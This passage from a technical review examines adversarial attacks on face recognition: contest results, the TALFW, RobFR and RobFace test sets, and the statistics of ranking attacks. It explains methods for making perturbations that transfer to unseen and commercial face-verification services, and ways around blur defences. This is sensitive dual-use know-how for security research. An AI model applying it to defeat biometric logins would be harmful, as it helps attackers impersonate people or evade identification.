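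This roughly matches Team-Roma's results. Against its model, grid occlusion succeeded 71.09% of the time and the MSB attack 81.75%, compared with 14.00% for evasion by SI-FGSM. PI-FGSM was in between at 40.63%. It spreads excess noise over neighbouring pixels, so its noise tends to form blocks, which survive a blur better. Gradient Ascent's restoration network defended better against PI-FGSM than the blur did, for both evasion and impersonation.

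Impersonation by SI-FGSM hardly affected either team's model. Team-Roma's EER rose from 4.11% to 4.48%, while Gradient Ascent's fell from 12.90% to 12.45%. Team-Roma's higher robustness score on this attack, 0.897, therefore comes mostly from its lower EER without the attack. Tremoço and colleagues call the blur remarkably effective against this attack, but they don't report running the same FaceNet model without it, which would be needed to measure what the blur contributed.

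Blurring belongs to an older family of defences that transform an image to remove the perturbation. According to *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (2026), these defences did especially well on ordinary photographs when the network had also trained on transformed images. Blurring removes facial detail as well as noise, and Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) note in *Iterative Window Mean Filter* that defences based on it tend to lose accuracy on genuine faces.

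Entrants also never faced an attacker who knew about their defence. Such an attacker can include the blur in the optimisation, maximising $s(G * x', t)$ instead of $s(x', t)$, which leads the search towards noise that survives blurring. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025) describes LowKey, an evasion attack that already includes a Gaussian blur in its calculations. Wang and colleagues developed a stronger defence, which averages small random windows of the image and then restores it with a diffusion model. Attacks adapted to the defence succeeded 77.4% of the time against this method, down from 99.4% against the previous best defence of this type. A plain blur would probably protect no better than their method.

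The attacks that worked best were the least useful for breaking into an account. The organisers used the grid and the MSB attack only for evasion, which at a login just keeps the attacker out. Only the two FGSM variants could let an attacker into another person's account, and they did comparatively badly against the two better models. Biometric Update's *Youverse-run challenge shows biometrics vulnerable to certain low-tech attacks* (2025) nevertheless presents the results as a warning to organisations that protect accounts with biometrics, because simple methods such as the grid consistently defeated the models.

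### A low success rate from a model that barely works

SaeidUCC had the lowest ASR of any entry on grid occlusion, 53.83% compared with Team-Roma's 71.09%. Ranking by ASR alone would make it the most robust model against this attack, even though its EER on unaltered faces was 39.24%. At the EER threshold, it rejects about two in five genuine pairs and accepts about two in five pairs of strangers, compared with half of each for random guessing.

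A model this poor can have a low ASR for evasion because it accepts so many pairs. It still matches some occluded faces to their owners' photographs, but it would also match many strangers' faces to those photographs.

The combined score includes the EER, so it should have reflected this, but it did not. SaeidUCC's robustness score on grid occlusion was 0.264, the best in the track, and Team-Roma's was 0.219. SaeidUCC would still have been ahead, by 0.281 to 0.277, if the formula had used the EER on unaltered faces instead.

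The flaw is easier to see in an extreme case, a system that gives every pair a random similarity and has a threshold so low that it accepts nearly all of them. Its EER is 50% and its ASR for evasion is close to zero, so it would score about 0.50 on grid occlusion, almost twice the score of the best real entry.

Comparing the models at the same false match rate gives the opposite order. The EERs for grid occlusion seem to come from occluded genuine pairs and unaltered pairs of strangers. If so, SaeidUCC's model rejects 42.82% of the occluded genuine pairs when it accepts 42.82% of strangers, while Team-Roma's model rejects only 24.17% when it accepts 24.17% of strangers. If Team-Roma lowered its threshold until it also accepted 42.82% of strangers, it would reject even fewer genuine pairs. Its 71.09% ASR therefore depends heavily on the threshold the organisers used to count successes, which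 they do not state.

The score works better once it includes both kinds of attack, because a system that accepts everyone cannot stop impersonation. A model that accepted half of all pairs at random would have an EER and an ASR of 50%, for a score of 0.25. SaeidUCC's overall score was slightly lower, at 0.2393. Tremoço and colleagues suggest that its adversarial training may not have matched the attacks in the test. Since the model already performed poorly on unaltered faces, its result is poor evidence about adversarial training in general.

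### An overall success rate without a formula

Three ways of averaging Team-Roma's six attack rows all fail to reproduce its overall ASR of 30.84%. The plain mean is 38.9%. Weighting the rows by number of attacks, five sixths of which are impersonation attacks, gives 19.5%. Averaging the evasion rows and the impersonation rows separately, and then taking the mean of the two, comes closest at 32.4%.

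Tremoço and colleagues do not explain how they calculated the overall figure. It can't be a fixed weighted average of evasion and impersonation with equal weights inside each group, because evasion would have to count for 46% to give Team-Roma's figure and 54% to give Gradient Ascent's. The organisers may have used a different threshold for the overall results.

Team-Roma's overall EER of 25.93% is higher than its EER in any single row. This is possible if each row alters only the genuine pairs or only the pairs of strangers, while the overall figure includes altered pairs of both kinds. One threshold then has to deal with genuine pairs that look less alike and strangers who look more alike.

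The missing weights affect the margin but not who won. Weighted by the number of attacks, Team-Roma's ASR would be 19.45% and Gradient Ascent's 19.53%, practically a tie. Team-Roma would then win because of its lower EER.

### A larger contest for detectors

A month after the IJCB results, a workshop at ICCV, a computer vision conference, presented a contest that ranked only detectors. The UniAttackData+ challenge drew 137 teams, and 12 reached the final. *UniAttackData+* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a much wider range of attacks, with 14 physical ones, such as printed photographs and resin masks, and 40 digital ones. Of the digital attacks, 16 are adversarial, and the rest edit faces or generate new ones.

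The dataset holds 18,250 real videos of 2,875 people and 679,097 fake ones, and about 39% of the fakes are adversarial. In *Benchmarking Unified Face Attack Detection via Hierarchical Prompt Tuning*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) explain that they applied every type of attack to every participant so that a detector could not do well just by memorising identities. Other researchers have since used part of the dataset as a benchmark, including in *Spoofing-aware Prompt Learning for Unified Physical-Digital Facial Attack Detection* (2025).

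Entrants trained on simpler attacks and faced more advanced ones in the test. The organisers ranked them by the average classification error rate (ACER), the mean of APCER and BPCER, with AUC as a tie-breaker. The winner, a team from Tencent and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, had an ACER of 0.144%. Ma and colleagues give no results by type of attack, so it is unclear whether the adversarial videos were harder or easier to catch than the rest. The contest also did not test whether those videos could fool a recognition model.

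The third-placed entry, from the company Akuvox, had an ACER of 0.53% but an EER of 48.60%. These two numbers can't come from the same images. With an ACER of 0.53%, APCER and BPCER add up to 1.06%, and the EER can't be higher than the larger of the two, so it could be at most 1.06%. The EER most likely comes from the validation data, which the organisers used to set the threshold. If so, the model was close to guessing on that data.

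The team's method may explain why it did so much better on the test. It converted all the test images into features, found the region containing 13 known real faces from the validation data, and labelled the 100 nearest test images as real. The rules barred entrants from training on the test data, but the organisers evidently did not count this as training. The method needs all the test images at once, whereas a login system has to classify each face as it arrives.

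## Fixed test sets built from attacks

A transfer attack produces altered photographs, and anyone who has them can test another model without running the attack again. The IJCB organisers used their images for a single contest and kept the test set private. Other researchers have published theirs, so every new model can be tested on the same images.

### TALFW and the attack behind it

In *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attack against Deep Face Recognition*, Zhong and Deng (2020) altered part of LFW and released the result as TALFW (Transferable Adversarial LFW). The images had to fool models that Zhong and Deng had never seen, so they first looked for the attack that transfers best.

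Developers train many face recognition networks as classifiers. For example, a network trained on CASIA-WebFace, a common collection of images of 10,575 people, learns to identify which of them an image shows. The developer then discards the classification layer and keeps the embedding. An attacker can therefore alter an image to push it towards one of the training identities (a label-level attack) or directly towards the target's embedding (a feature-level attack).

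A weakness of the label-level attack is that the target person is usually not one of the training identities, so the attacker has to use whichever identity the network assigns to the target's photograph. If that identity has a similarity of only 0.4 to the target, an image that matches it exactly also has a similarity of only 0.4 to the target, even on the surrogate. A second network trained on other people may not have that identity at all. The feature-level attack instead aims at the target's own face, which every network can turn into an embedding.

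Zhong and Deng tested both kinds on 10,000 impersonation pairs, with an L-infinity limit of 10 and thresholds set to a false match rate of 0.1%. The surrogate and target models had the same architecture but were trained on different photographs. The table gives attack success rates for three of the twelve combinations.

| Surrogate's data → target's data | Label-level | Feature-level | Feature-level with dropout | Feature-level with momentum and input diversity | All three additions |
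|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace → MS-Celeb-1M | 1.2% | 5.0% | 25.8% | 50.2% | 64.0% |
| MS-Celeb-1M → VGGFace2 | 11.7% | 25.2% | 54.6% | 80.7% | 90.1% |
| VGGFace2 → CASIA-WebFace | 31.9% | 66.0% | 91.9% | 91.9% | 96.8% |

The feature-level attack did at least twice as well in each of these rows. Zhong and Deng suggest that networks are more alike in how they arrange faces than in how they assign labels. The plain feature-level attack, FIM, was the weakest method in Zhou and colleagues' comparison five years later.

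The dropout column shows their own contribution, DFANet. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it does not rely too heavily on any of them. DFANet uses it during the attack instead. At step $k$, the attacker draws a random mask $M_i^k$ for each convolutional layer $i$ and multiplies the layer's output $o_i^k$ by it:

$$\tilde{o}_i^{\,k} = M_i^k \odot o_i^k, \qquad \text{each entry of } M_i^k \text{ is 0 with probability } p_d \text{ and 1 otherwise}$$

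If a layer outputs (2.0, 0.5, 1.0, 3.0) and the mask is (1, 1, 0, 1), the next layer receives (2.0, 0.5, 0, 3.0). The attacker computes the gradient on this masked network, updates the image by one step, and draws new masks. Over 1,500 steps, the attacker optimizes the image against 1,500 slightly different surrogates, and so gets something like an ensemble from a single trained network.

The drop rate $p_d$ needs tuning. If it is too low, the surrogates are almost identical, and if it is too high, they can no longer recognise faces and their gradients become useless. A rate of 0.1 worked well for ResNet-50, while Zhong and Deng used 0.025 for the much smaller MobileNet. Dropout made the images less effective against the surrogate but more effective against the targets.

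Dropout adds less to attacks that already use momentum and input diversity, because those methods achieve much of the same effect. Against Face++, a commercial service, an ensemble attack with both methods succeeded 83.6% of the time without dropout and 88.4% with it.

### How TALFW was built and what it found

LFW's standard test has 3,000 pairs that show the same person and 3,000 that show two different people. Together they use 7,701 photographs. Zhong and Deng proceeded as follows:

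1. They chose a small set of photographs that appear in as many of the pairs as possible.
2. They cropped and aligned each chosen face and computed an alteration on their own unpublished models.
3. They reversed the alignment and placed the altered face back in the original photograph of 250 by 250 pixels.

The third step matters because systems crop faces differently. With a full photograph, each system can do its own cropping, and the photograph can be submitted directly to a commercial service. The finished set contains 4,069 altered photographs. Zhong and Deng call the changes nearly imperceptible but do not give the perturbation budget for TALFW itself.

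They sent each pair to four commercial services once, with no chance to adjust the images.

| Model or service | Accuracy on LFW | Accuracy on TALFW |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 99.47% | 69.28% |
| Microsoft | 98.12% | 70.93% |
| Baidu | 97.72% | 72.07% |
| Face++ | 96.95% | 73.90% |
| ArcFace, ResNet-100 | 99.82% | 63.45% |
| ArcFace, MobileNet | 99.35% | 50.77% |

These figures are accuracies, not attack success rates, and half of the pairs are genuine. A system that accepts every pair gets 50%, so the smaller ArcFace model did no better than chance. LFW's usual protocol sets the threshold on nine tenths of the pairs and tests it on the rest. If Zhong and Deng refitted thresholds to the altered pairs in this way, accuracy could hardly fall below 50%. A deployed system keeps a threshold set on clean photographs, so it might do worse.

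The four services rank in exactly the opposite order on the two sets, possibly because the more accurate services were more similar to the private surrogates, which would make the images transfer better to them. In that case, their lower scores would not mean they were easier to attack in general.

Zhong and Deng also tested defences on a network that scored 54.15% on TALFW without one. They considered only settings that kept accuracy on LFW at 99% or more. JPEG compression raised the TALFW score to 73.93%, a Gaussian blur to 77.95%, and adversarial training to 82.17%. As in the IJCB contest, the attackers had not allowed for the blur.

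All these results are for models from 2020. The services have had six years to replace those models, so the scores don't show how robust their current ones are. Attacks have also improved, as with the 2025 transfer attack by Zhou and colleagues.

### Running the same attacks on every model

RobFR, a library by Yang and colleagues, standardises the attack procedure rather than the images. It runs the same attacks on each model whose internals the evaluator can access. The published results cover 15 ordinary models, nine models with defences and two commercial services. The tests of the commercial services used attack images computed on surrogate models.

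For each pair $i$, the library looks for the smallest budget $\epsilon_i$ at which the attack succeeds. It raises the budget until it finds a success and then narrows the value down by repeated halving. The attack success rate at any budget $\epsilon$ is the share of pairs that need no more than that:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\epsilon_i \le \epsilon\big]$$

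Plotting this for every $\epsilon$ gives a curve that starts near zero and rises as the budget grows. The curves of two models can cross. Take an invented example with ten pairs, where the smallest successful budgets are:

- Model A: 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 9, 10, 11, 12, 12
- Model B: 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7

| Budget | ASR, model A | ASR, model B | Model that looks more robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0% | B |
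| 4 | 50% | 20% | B |
| 5 | 50% | 50% | Neither |
| 6 | 50% | 80% | A |
| 8 | 50% | 100% | A |
| 12 | 100% | 100% | Neither |

Model B would appear perfectly robust in a contest with a budget of 3 and defenceless in one with a budget of 8. Yang and colleagues also report the median of the smallest budgets, which is 6 for model A and 5.5 for model B. The models look nearly equal by this measure, even though half of model A's pairs fail under tiny changes. An operator worried about faint noise should therefore prefer model B.

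### What RobFR found about architecture, loss and training

Higher accuracy did not bring much robustness. White-box attacks still defeated models trained with ArcFace and CosFace, two methods known for accurate recognition, by making tiny changes to the images. For half of the evasion pairs, the basic iterated attack could succeed by changing each pixel value by at most 1.06 to 1.78, depending on the model, on a scale from 0 to 255.

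Yang and colleagues also conclude that architecture matters more for robustness than the loss function, the formula that training minimises. Their measurements support this only for evasion. The table below gives results for C&W, their strongest white-box attack, on eight models with the same loss but different architectures, and on five with the same architecture but different losses. Each range runs from the least robust model's median to the most robust model's, in root-mean-square change per pixel value.

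| What differs | Evasion | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 0.59–0.85 | 0.39–0.55 |
| Loss function | 0.70–0.85 | 0.49–0.71 |

For impersonation, the range is wider across losses (0.22) than across architectures (0.16). One of the five models used AM-Softmax and another used CosFace. Yang and colleagues give the same formula for both losses, yet the models' medians for evasion were 0.74 and 0.85. Even the comparison of losses must therefore partly reflect something other than the formula, perhaps the settings or the length of training.

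Larger networks generally resisted attacks better than lightweight ones designed for phones, but the advantage was modest. The ordinary model most robust to evasion still failed on half its pairs at an average change of less than one unit out of 255.

Adversarial training made a much bigger difference. The standard version raised the median change needed for evasion under an L-infinity limit to 10.34, roughly six to ten times the figures for ordinary models. But accuracy on unaltered LFW pairs fell to 91.3%, compared with at least 98.2% for the ordinary models. The network was trained against L-infinity changes of up to 8, and it gained less against changes measured by the L2 norm. The median change needed for evasion with C&W was 2.06, about two and a half to four times the figures for ordinary models.

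The adversarially trained network that Zhong and Deng tested kept an accuracy of 99.62% on LFW, apparently a much better trade-off between accuracy and robustness. However, they had chosen it partly for its accuracy and tested it only on transferred images, so its robustness to white-box attacks is unknown.

A weaker attack can make a defence look more robust than it is, as the results for JPEG compression show. Its median for evasion was 1.36 under the basic iterated attack, well above that of any undefended model, but 0.75 under C&W, which is about average for an undefended model.

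For the commercial services, Yang and colleagues developed a transfer attack that covers four small squares of the face at each step, centred on randomly chosen landmarks such as the eyes. This stops the attack from relying on the few regions that are most informative to the surrogate. The attack succeeded against Microsoft's service on 76.7% of evasion attempts and 65.0% of impersonation attempts. It succeeded less often against Tencent's service, but Yang and colleagues still judged that service unreliable for security purposes.

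### RobFace: choosing images that predict an attack's result

Rerunning attacks takes hours and usually requires access to the model's internals. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems*, tried to get similar results from a fixed test set, RobFace. Like TALFW's images, RobFace's have to fool as many models as possible, but their relative success rates across models also have to roughly match those of a white-box attack.

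The set covers eight kinds of change: noise under L2 and L-infinity limits, glasses, face masks, lighting, lens distortion, age and pose. Zhang and Sun built each part separately:

1. They took 6,000 pairs of photographs from standard collections and one surrogate network.
2. For each pair, they altered one photograph in about 100 gradient steps. They kept a new version only if it moved the similarity further in the wrong direction than every earlier one, which gave them a range from harmless to highly effective. For glasses, this produced around 600,000 candidates.
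3. They ran projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard white-box attack, on five networks to measure the robust accuracy of each.
4. A genetic algorithm, a kind of evolutionary search, looked for a subset of candidates on which the five networks' results matched their PGD results as closely as possible. For glasses, it kept 2,334.

The last step measures the match with the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two sets of numbers lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. In an invented example of the selection, image 1 fools only network C, image 2 fools B and C, image 3 fools all three networks, and image 4 fools only A.

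| | Network A | Network B | Network C | Correlation with PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy under PGD | 80% | 50% | 20% | |
| Score on images 1 to 3 | 67% | 33% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Score on images 1 to 4 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 0.87 |

The algorithm would leave out image 4, because it makes the most robust network look weaker. On images 1 to 3, the three networks' scores correlate perfectly with their PGD results but are well below them, so the set predicts the networks' order and spacing but not their actual PGD results.

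Selecting for correlation alone would overfit, so the algorithm also favours images that fool many networks and subsets that separate the networks clearly. Without these two criteria, the correlation for glasses was 1.0 on the five networks used for selection but −0.83 on the others, which the set ranked in nearly reverse order.

### How well RobFace agrees with slower methods

With the full method, the correlation with PGD across all the networks was lowest for glasses (0.90) and L-infinity noise (0.92), which are closest to what competitors in the face contests submit. It was highest for masks, lighting, age and pose, at 0.99.

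These figures include the five networks that Zhang and Sun used to select the images. On the networks they held back, the correlation averaged 0.95. They list nine networks, which should leave four, but their text mentions three. Unrelated scores would reach a correlation of 0.95 by chance about one time in ten with three networks, and about one time in 40 with four. Zhang and Sun repeated the comparison for eight kinds of change, but always on the same few networks.

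They also compared RobFace with CLEVER, a method based on formal analysis. CLEVER estimates the Lipschitz constant $K$, which limits how fast a model's output can change as the image changes. If a genuine pair's similarity is 0.20 above the threshold and $K$ is 0.1 per unit of L2 change, no alteration smaller than 2 units can make the system reject the pair. An exact constant would therefore prove that the system withstands all alterations below a certain size, which testing with attacks cannot prove. Computing the exact constant is impractical for large networks, so CLEVER approximates it.

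CLEVER applies only to the two kinds of noise. Zhang and Sun report correlations of 0.48 and 0.63 for these but do not make clear whether they are comparing CLEVER with RobFace or with PGD. If it is RobFace, the agreement is mediocre. If it is PGD, the two reference methods disagree too much for any test set to match both closely. Either way, the figures conflict with Zhang and Sun's project page, which claims a strong correlation with both methods for every kind of change.

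There is much stronger evidence that RobFace saves time. Testing a network on one kind of change took an average of about 40 seconds with RobFace, 96 minutes with PGD and two and a half hours with CLEVER across the nine networks. Zhang and Sun report that RobFace took 0.3% of PGD's time and 0.5% of CLEVER's, although their timings for the individual networks imply 0.7% and 0.4%.

Building the set takes nearly ten hours of computing for each kind of change, plus the PGD runs on five networks. After about 11 tests, using the set instead of running PGD saves as much time as building it took, based on the average PGD time. A company that tests every new version of its model would reach that number fairly soon.

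### What a fixed set gains and loses

In a live contest, the attacks change from year to year, so a better result may come from a stronger model or a weaker group of entrants. A fixed set uses the same images every time, so any change in the score comes from the system under test. Anyone can check a published result by running the set again. The set also works on a service that returns only a similarity score, and it needs only one comparison per image pair.

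The main drawback of a fixed test set is that its images were made to fool surrogate models, not the model under test. A good score may only mean that the model differs from the surrogates. When Zhong and Deng ran the plain feature-level attack on a ResNet-50 surrogate, the images fooled SENet-50, a close relative, 39.9% of the time but Inception-ResNet only 11.6% of the time. Adding dropout, momentum and input diversity raised the rates to 99.7% and 87.6%, which removed most of Inception-ResNet's apparent robustness.

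The choice of attack can even reverse the order of two models. Zhong and Deng also attacked two networks that had trained with different losses, softmax and triplet, using the same CosFace surrogate each time:

| Attack used to make the images | ASR, softmax network | ASR, triplet network |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-level attack | 11.8% | 14.1% |
| With dropout | 53.9% | 40.9% |
| With dropout, momentum and input diversity | 82.3% | 88.4% |

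The softmax network looks more robust in the first and last rows and less robust in the middle one. Someone who published only one of these three sets would have determined the networks' ranking by their choice of attack. Entrants in a live contest could try something else if they noticed that their images failed on one network, but a fixed set keeps the weaknesses of the attack used to build it.

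Developers can also train on a public test set. Zhang and Sun retrained one of their networks on RobFace's own images, which raised its score for glasses from 0 to 0.98. When they repeated the selection with a different random seed, the network scored 0.52 on the new set. They attribute the remaining improvement to real robustness, because the retraining amounted to adversarial training. They may be partly right, but a new seed only changes which candidate images the algorithm picks. The new images probably came from the same photographs and the same surrogate, so the network may have learned only to handle images of that type. Running PGD on the retrained network would separate the two explanations, but Zhang and Sun report no such test.

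They propose that the evaluator keep the seed secret and draw a new set when needed. This makes cheating harder but makes results less repeatable, since outsiders cannot check a score on images they do not have. The evaluator could publish each set after using it and draw another for the next round, but scores from different rounds would be comparable only if the sets were equally difficult.

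## What a ranking by attack success rate can and cannot show

Contest scores are just as hard to compare because the main contests and test sets differ in almost everything that affects attack success rate (ASR).

| Contest or test set | Ranks | Access to the target | Budget | Images or pairs | Score | Held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS 2017 | Attackers and defenders | None, attacks must transfer | L-infinity, 4 to 16 | 5,000 photographs | Mean success rate over all opponents | Final photographs, other teams' entries |
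| CVPR 2021, white-box | Attackers | Gradients while the program runs | L-infinity, 8 or 4 | 20,000 photographs in the final | Mean error rate over 15 networks | Networks used after the first stage |
| CVPR 2021, unrestricted | Attackers | Five submissions a day | No pixel limit | 5,000 photographs in the final | Human grade for each successful image | Networks, final photographs |
| AISC 2022, face track | Attackers | Unclear | A patch, size unclear | LFW, number unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
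| MLSEC 2022, face track | Attackers | Unlimited queries, exact confidence | Structural similarity of at least 0.5 | 90 pairs | Total confidence | The model's internals |
| IJCB 2025, resilience | Defenders | None, attacks come from an ArcFace surrogate | Not stated | 11,000 genuine pairs, 100,000 pairs of strangers | (1 − EER) × (1 − ASR) | Test images, mix and settings of the attacks |
| TALFW | Models | None, images come from private surrogates | Not stated | 6,000 pairs | Accuracy | Nothing |
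| RobFace | Models | None, images come from one surrogate | Separate limits for eight kinds of change | 2,334 images for glasses | Share of images the model gets right | Nothing, or the random seed |

The details for AISC 2022 come from the AI-generated summary of Dong and colleagues' report. Of the other attack contests, only MLSEC ranked entrants on the same images and model they had practised on.

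### How large a lead has to be

Suppose a contest runs two attacks on the same 1,000 face pairs. Attack A succeeds on 600 and attack B on 570.

| | B succeeds | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 520 | 80 | 600 |
| A fails | 50 | 350 | 400 |
| Total | 570 | 430 | 1,000 |

Another 1,000 pairs would have given slightly different totals. The standard error measures how much a result typically varies for this reason. If A and B had each faced their own sample of pairs, the standard error of the gap between them would be

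$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{1000} + \frac{0.57 \times 0.43}{1000}} \approx 0.022$$

A's lead of 0.03 is about 1.4 standard errors. Two equally good attacks would differ by at least that much about one time in six, so the lead is weak evidence that A is better.

But both attacks faced the same pairs. On 870 of them they had the same result, so those pairs don't favour either attack. That leaves the 130 pairs on which one succeeded and the other failed. If the attacks were equally good, each of these would be like a coin toss, and A's lead in standard errors is

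$$\frac{80 - 50}{\sqrt{80 + 50}} \approx 2.6$$

By McNemar's test, chance alone would produce a lead this large less than one time in 100. The two totals are not enough to run the test, so organisers would have to publish each entrant's result on every pair.

Both calculations assume that the pairs are unrelated, but face pairs often are related. In MLSEC, each of the ten celebrities appeared in 18 of the 90 pairs. If one of them was easy to impersonate, all nine pairs with that person as the target became easier. When each person contributes $m$ pairs and the results for the same person have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance grows by a factor of roughly $1 + (m-1)\rho$. Suppose the 1,000 pairs come from 100 people with ten pairs each, and A's advantage over B has a correlation of 0.2 between pairs from the same person. The factor is then 2.8, and A's lead shrinks from 2.6 standard errors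 to about 1.6. Adding new people would therefore make the ranking more reliable than adding more pairs of the same people.

The same problem affects the close result of 2017. TSAIL finished 0.48 percentage points ahead of Huang over 525,000 attempts, according to Kurakin and colleagues. If the attempts were independent and the two teams had been scored on separate samples, that lead would be about six standard errors. But each photograph appears 105 times, once for every defence. If all 105 results for a photograph always agreed, there would in effect be 5,000 attempts, and the lead would be 0.6 standard errors. The totals don't show how closely those results agreed.

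An attack that succeeds on every pair in a competition may still fail on others. The top four in MLSEC, whose scores were all close to the maximum, fooled the model on all 90 pairs. An attack that succeeds 97% of the time would also fool the model on all 90 about 6% of the time, even if success on one pair did not make success on the others more likely.

### What the entries show together

In the same example, pooling the entries tightens the upper limit on robust accuracy. Attack A alone limits it to 40%. At least one of the two attacks succeeds on 520 + 80 + 50 = 650 pairs, so adding the losing attack lowers the limit by five percentage points, to 35%.

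A low-ranked attack can still succeed on pairs where higher-ranked attacks fail. Suppose attack C succeeds on only 300 pairs, including 100 on which both A and B fail. C has half of A's success rate, but including it lowers the limit from 35% to 25%. An organiser who kept only the top two attacks for future tests would miss those 100 failures. The organisers of the 2021 white-box contest put the top five attacks into their public benchmark, but a different five might have found more failures in total.

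A pooled result is valid only if every attack kept to the same budget and targeted the same model at the same threshold. The model must also produce the same output each time it processes the same image. Some defences resize images at random, which makes the output vary. Suppose such a model is wrong about any altered version of a photograph 5% of the time, by chance. If 20 entrants each submit one version, there is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds, and the pooled result would make the model look much weaker than it is against a single attempt.

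### The mean and the worst case

When a contest has several hidden models, the organisers have to combine several success rates into one score. Take two attacks on three models:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 90% | 80% | 10% | 60.0% | 10% |
| Attack B | 62% | 58% | 55% | 58.3% | 55% |

Attack A has the higher mean success rate, but attack B has the higher success rate in the worst case. A is the better choice for someone who expects to test systems like models 1 and 2, while someone who knows nothing about the next system has good reason to prefer B.

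The mean also depends on which models are in the test. If the organisers added a fourth model that behaved exactly like model 3, A's mean would fall to 47.5% and B's would be 57.5%. In 2017 the targets were the defending teams' submissions, so a popular type of defence counted many times.

In that contest, ranking the five leading non-targeted attacks by their lowest success rate would have moved TSAIL from first place to fourth and toshi_k from fifth to second. The difference was even larger in the defence track, where TSAIL's winning defence classified 95.3% of attacked images correctly on average but only 11.8% under the attack that hurt it most. Rafael Moraes's entry came 24th with an average of 87.2%, but its lowest result, 53.6%, was better than any other defence's lowest result. An operator who expects attackers to keep trying different methods should care more about the lowest result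 than the average.

Ranking attacks by their worst case can let one unusual target decide the whole order. This method would have left every targeted attack in 2017 tied at zero. If organisers publish the success rate for every model, readers can choose the measure that fits their situation.

### Measuring stability

Organisers could test the four kinds of stability as follows.

| Stable across | What the organisers vary | What they could report |
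|---|---|---|
| Runs | The random starting point of the attack | Range of success rates, and the share of pairs that succeed every time |
| Pairs | The people in the photographs | Success rate for each person, including the lowest |
| Models | The hidden target | Lowest success rate as well as the mean |
| Processing | Face detector, resizing, compression | Success rate afterwards as a share of the rate before |

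An attack can have the same overall success rate under every condition and still be unstable, because it may succeed on different pairs each time. A stricter measure counts only the pairs on which it succeeds under every condition $c$ in a set $C$:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{every}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{c \in C} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{success on pair } i \text{ under condition } c\big]$$

Replacing the minimum with a maximum gives the share of pairs on which the attack succeeds at least once. Suppose two attacks each succeed on 60% of pairs in each of three runs. Attack A succeeds on the same pairs every time, so the minimum and the maximum both give 60%. Attack B has an independent 60% chance on every pair in every run, so it succeeds all three times on 0.6³ = 21.6% of pairs and at least once on 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6%.

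Attack A is more stable, but an evaluator learns more about the model from attack B. If the model always gives the same answer to the same image, B's three runs together show that its robust accuracy is at most 6.4%, compared with at most 40% for A. Organisers who want attacks that are both strong and stable need to score strength and stability separately. Otherwise they may discard an unpredictable attack that finds far more failures.

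### What happens when the face detector changes

Image processing can change success rates enough to reorder the attacks. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025) tested evasion on 3,000 high-resolution photographs of 300 celebrities. The attacker had full knowledge of the ArcFace network but did not know which of seven detectors the system used to find and crop the face.

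The study compared the LowKey, momentum and TIP-IM attacks. TIP-IM rotates and shifts the image at each step and steers it towards other people's faces. It had an L-infinity limit of 12, while the other two had a limit of 8.

| Detector used for the attack | Detector in the system | LowKey | Momentum | TIP-IM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | MTCNN | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| MTCNN | OpenCV | 66% | 69% | 84% |
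| OpenCV | MTCNN | 94% | 93% | 97% |
| Dlib | Dlib | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dlib | MTCNN | 53% | 64% | 81% |
| Centerface | OpenCV | 22% | 31% | 51% |

Almost every attack succeeded when tested with the same face detector it was computed with. With a different detector, the success rate fell by up to 78 percentage points, even though the recognition network was the same. Attacks computed with OpenCV's crops transferred best, with success rates of at least 90% on every other detector.

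TIP-IM did best in most of the mismatched cases, but its higher limit on pixel changes could explain that. LowKey and the momentum attack had the same limit, so comparing them is fairer. On Dlib's crops, which LowKey had been computed for, LowKey reduced the average similarity between an altered image and its original to −0.62, while the momentum attack reached only −0.22. On MTCNN's crops of the same images, LowKey was the weaker attack, with an average similarity of 0.71 compared with 0.62 for the momentum attack.

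The researchers visualised which parts of a face ArcFace relied on and found that these changed with the crop. Noise aimed at the parts used with one crop may therefore miss those used with another. This is only part of the explanation, because the overlap between two detectors' crops accounted for 15% of the variation in how much effectiveness the attacks lost.

An attack can also weaken itself by changing how the detector crops the face. The results in the table use the crop from the original photograph. When the researchers had MTCNN find the face again in the altered image, the crop changed slightly and LowKey's average similarity rose from −0.58 to −0.30. A deployed system always has to find the face in the image it receives, so even the success rates for matching detectors are probably somewhat too high.

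The study also concludes that the resizing method hardly matters. Most of its results support this, but the momentum attack failed almost completely when the attacker used nearest-neighbour resizing, which keeps some pixels and discards the rest. The average similarity between the altered images and the originals was then between 0.87 and 0.99.

As a remedy, the researchers averaged each step of an attack over five random detectors and four random resizings. For attacks computed with MTCNN and tested on OpenCV, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% for LowKey, from 69% to 89% for the momentum attack, and from 84% to 90% for TIP-IM. This closed the gap of 18 percentage points between LowKey and TIP-IM, so the gap came more from cropping than from how well each attack could fool ArcFace. The random crops came from the same software library as the detectors in the test, so the gain may be smaller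 on detectors from outside that library.

A contest that gives entrants faces already cropped to the network's input size cannot measure any of this. Organisers could instead supply full photographs and run the final on several detectors without naming them in advance.

### How the threshold changes the order

The study of detectors counted successes at a false match rate of 5%, which is quite loose. At a stricter rate, evasion would succeed more often and impersonation less often. Changing the threshold can also reverse the order of two attacks with the same goal, as in this example with 100 pairs for each attack:

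| Attack | Similarity after the attack | ASR at a threshold of 0.30 | ASR at a threshold of 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation A | 0.45 on 50 pairs, 0.20 on 50 | 50% | 50% |
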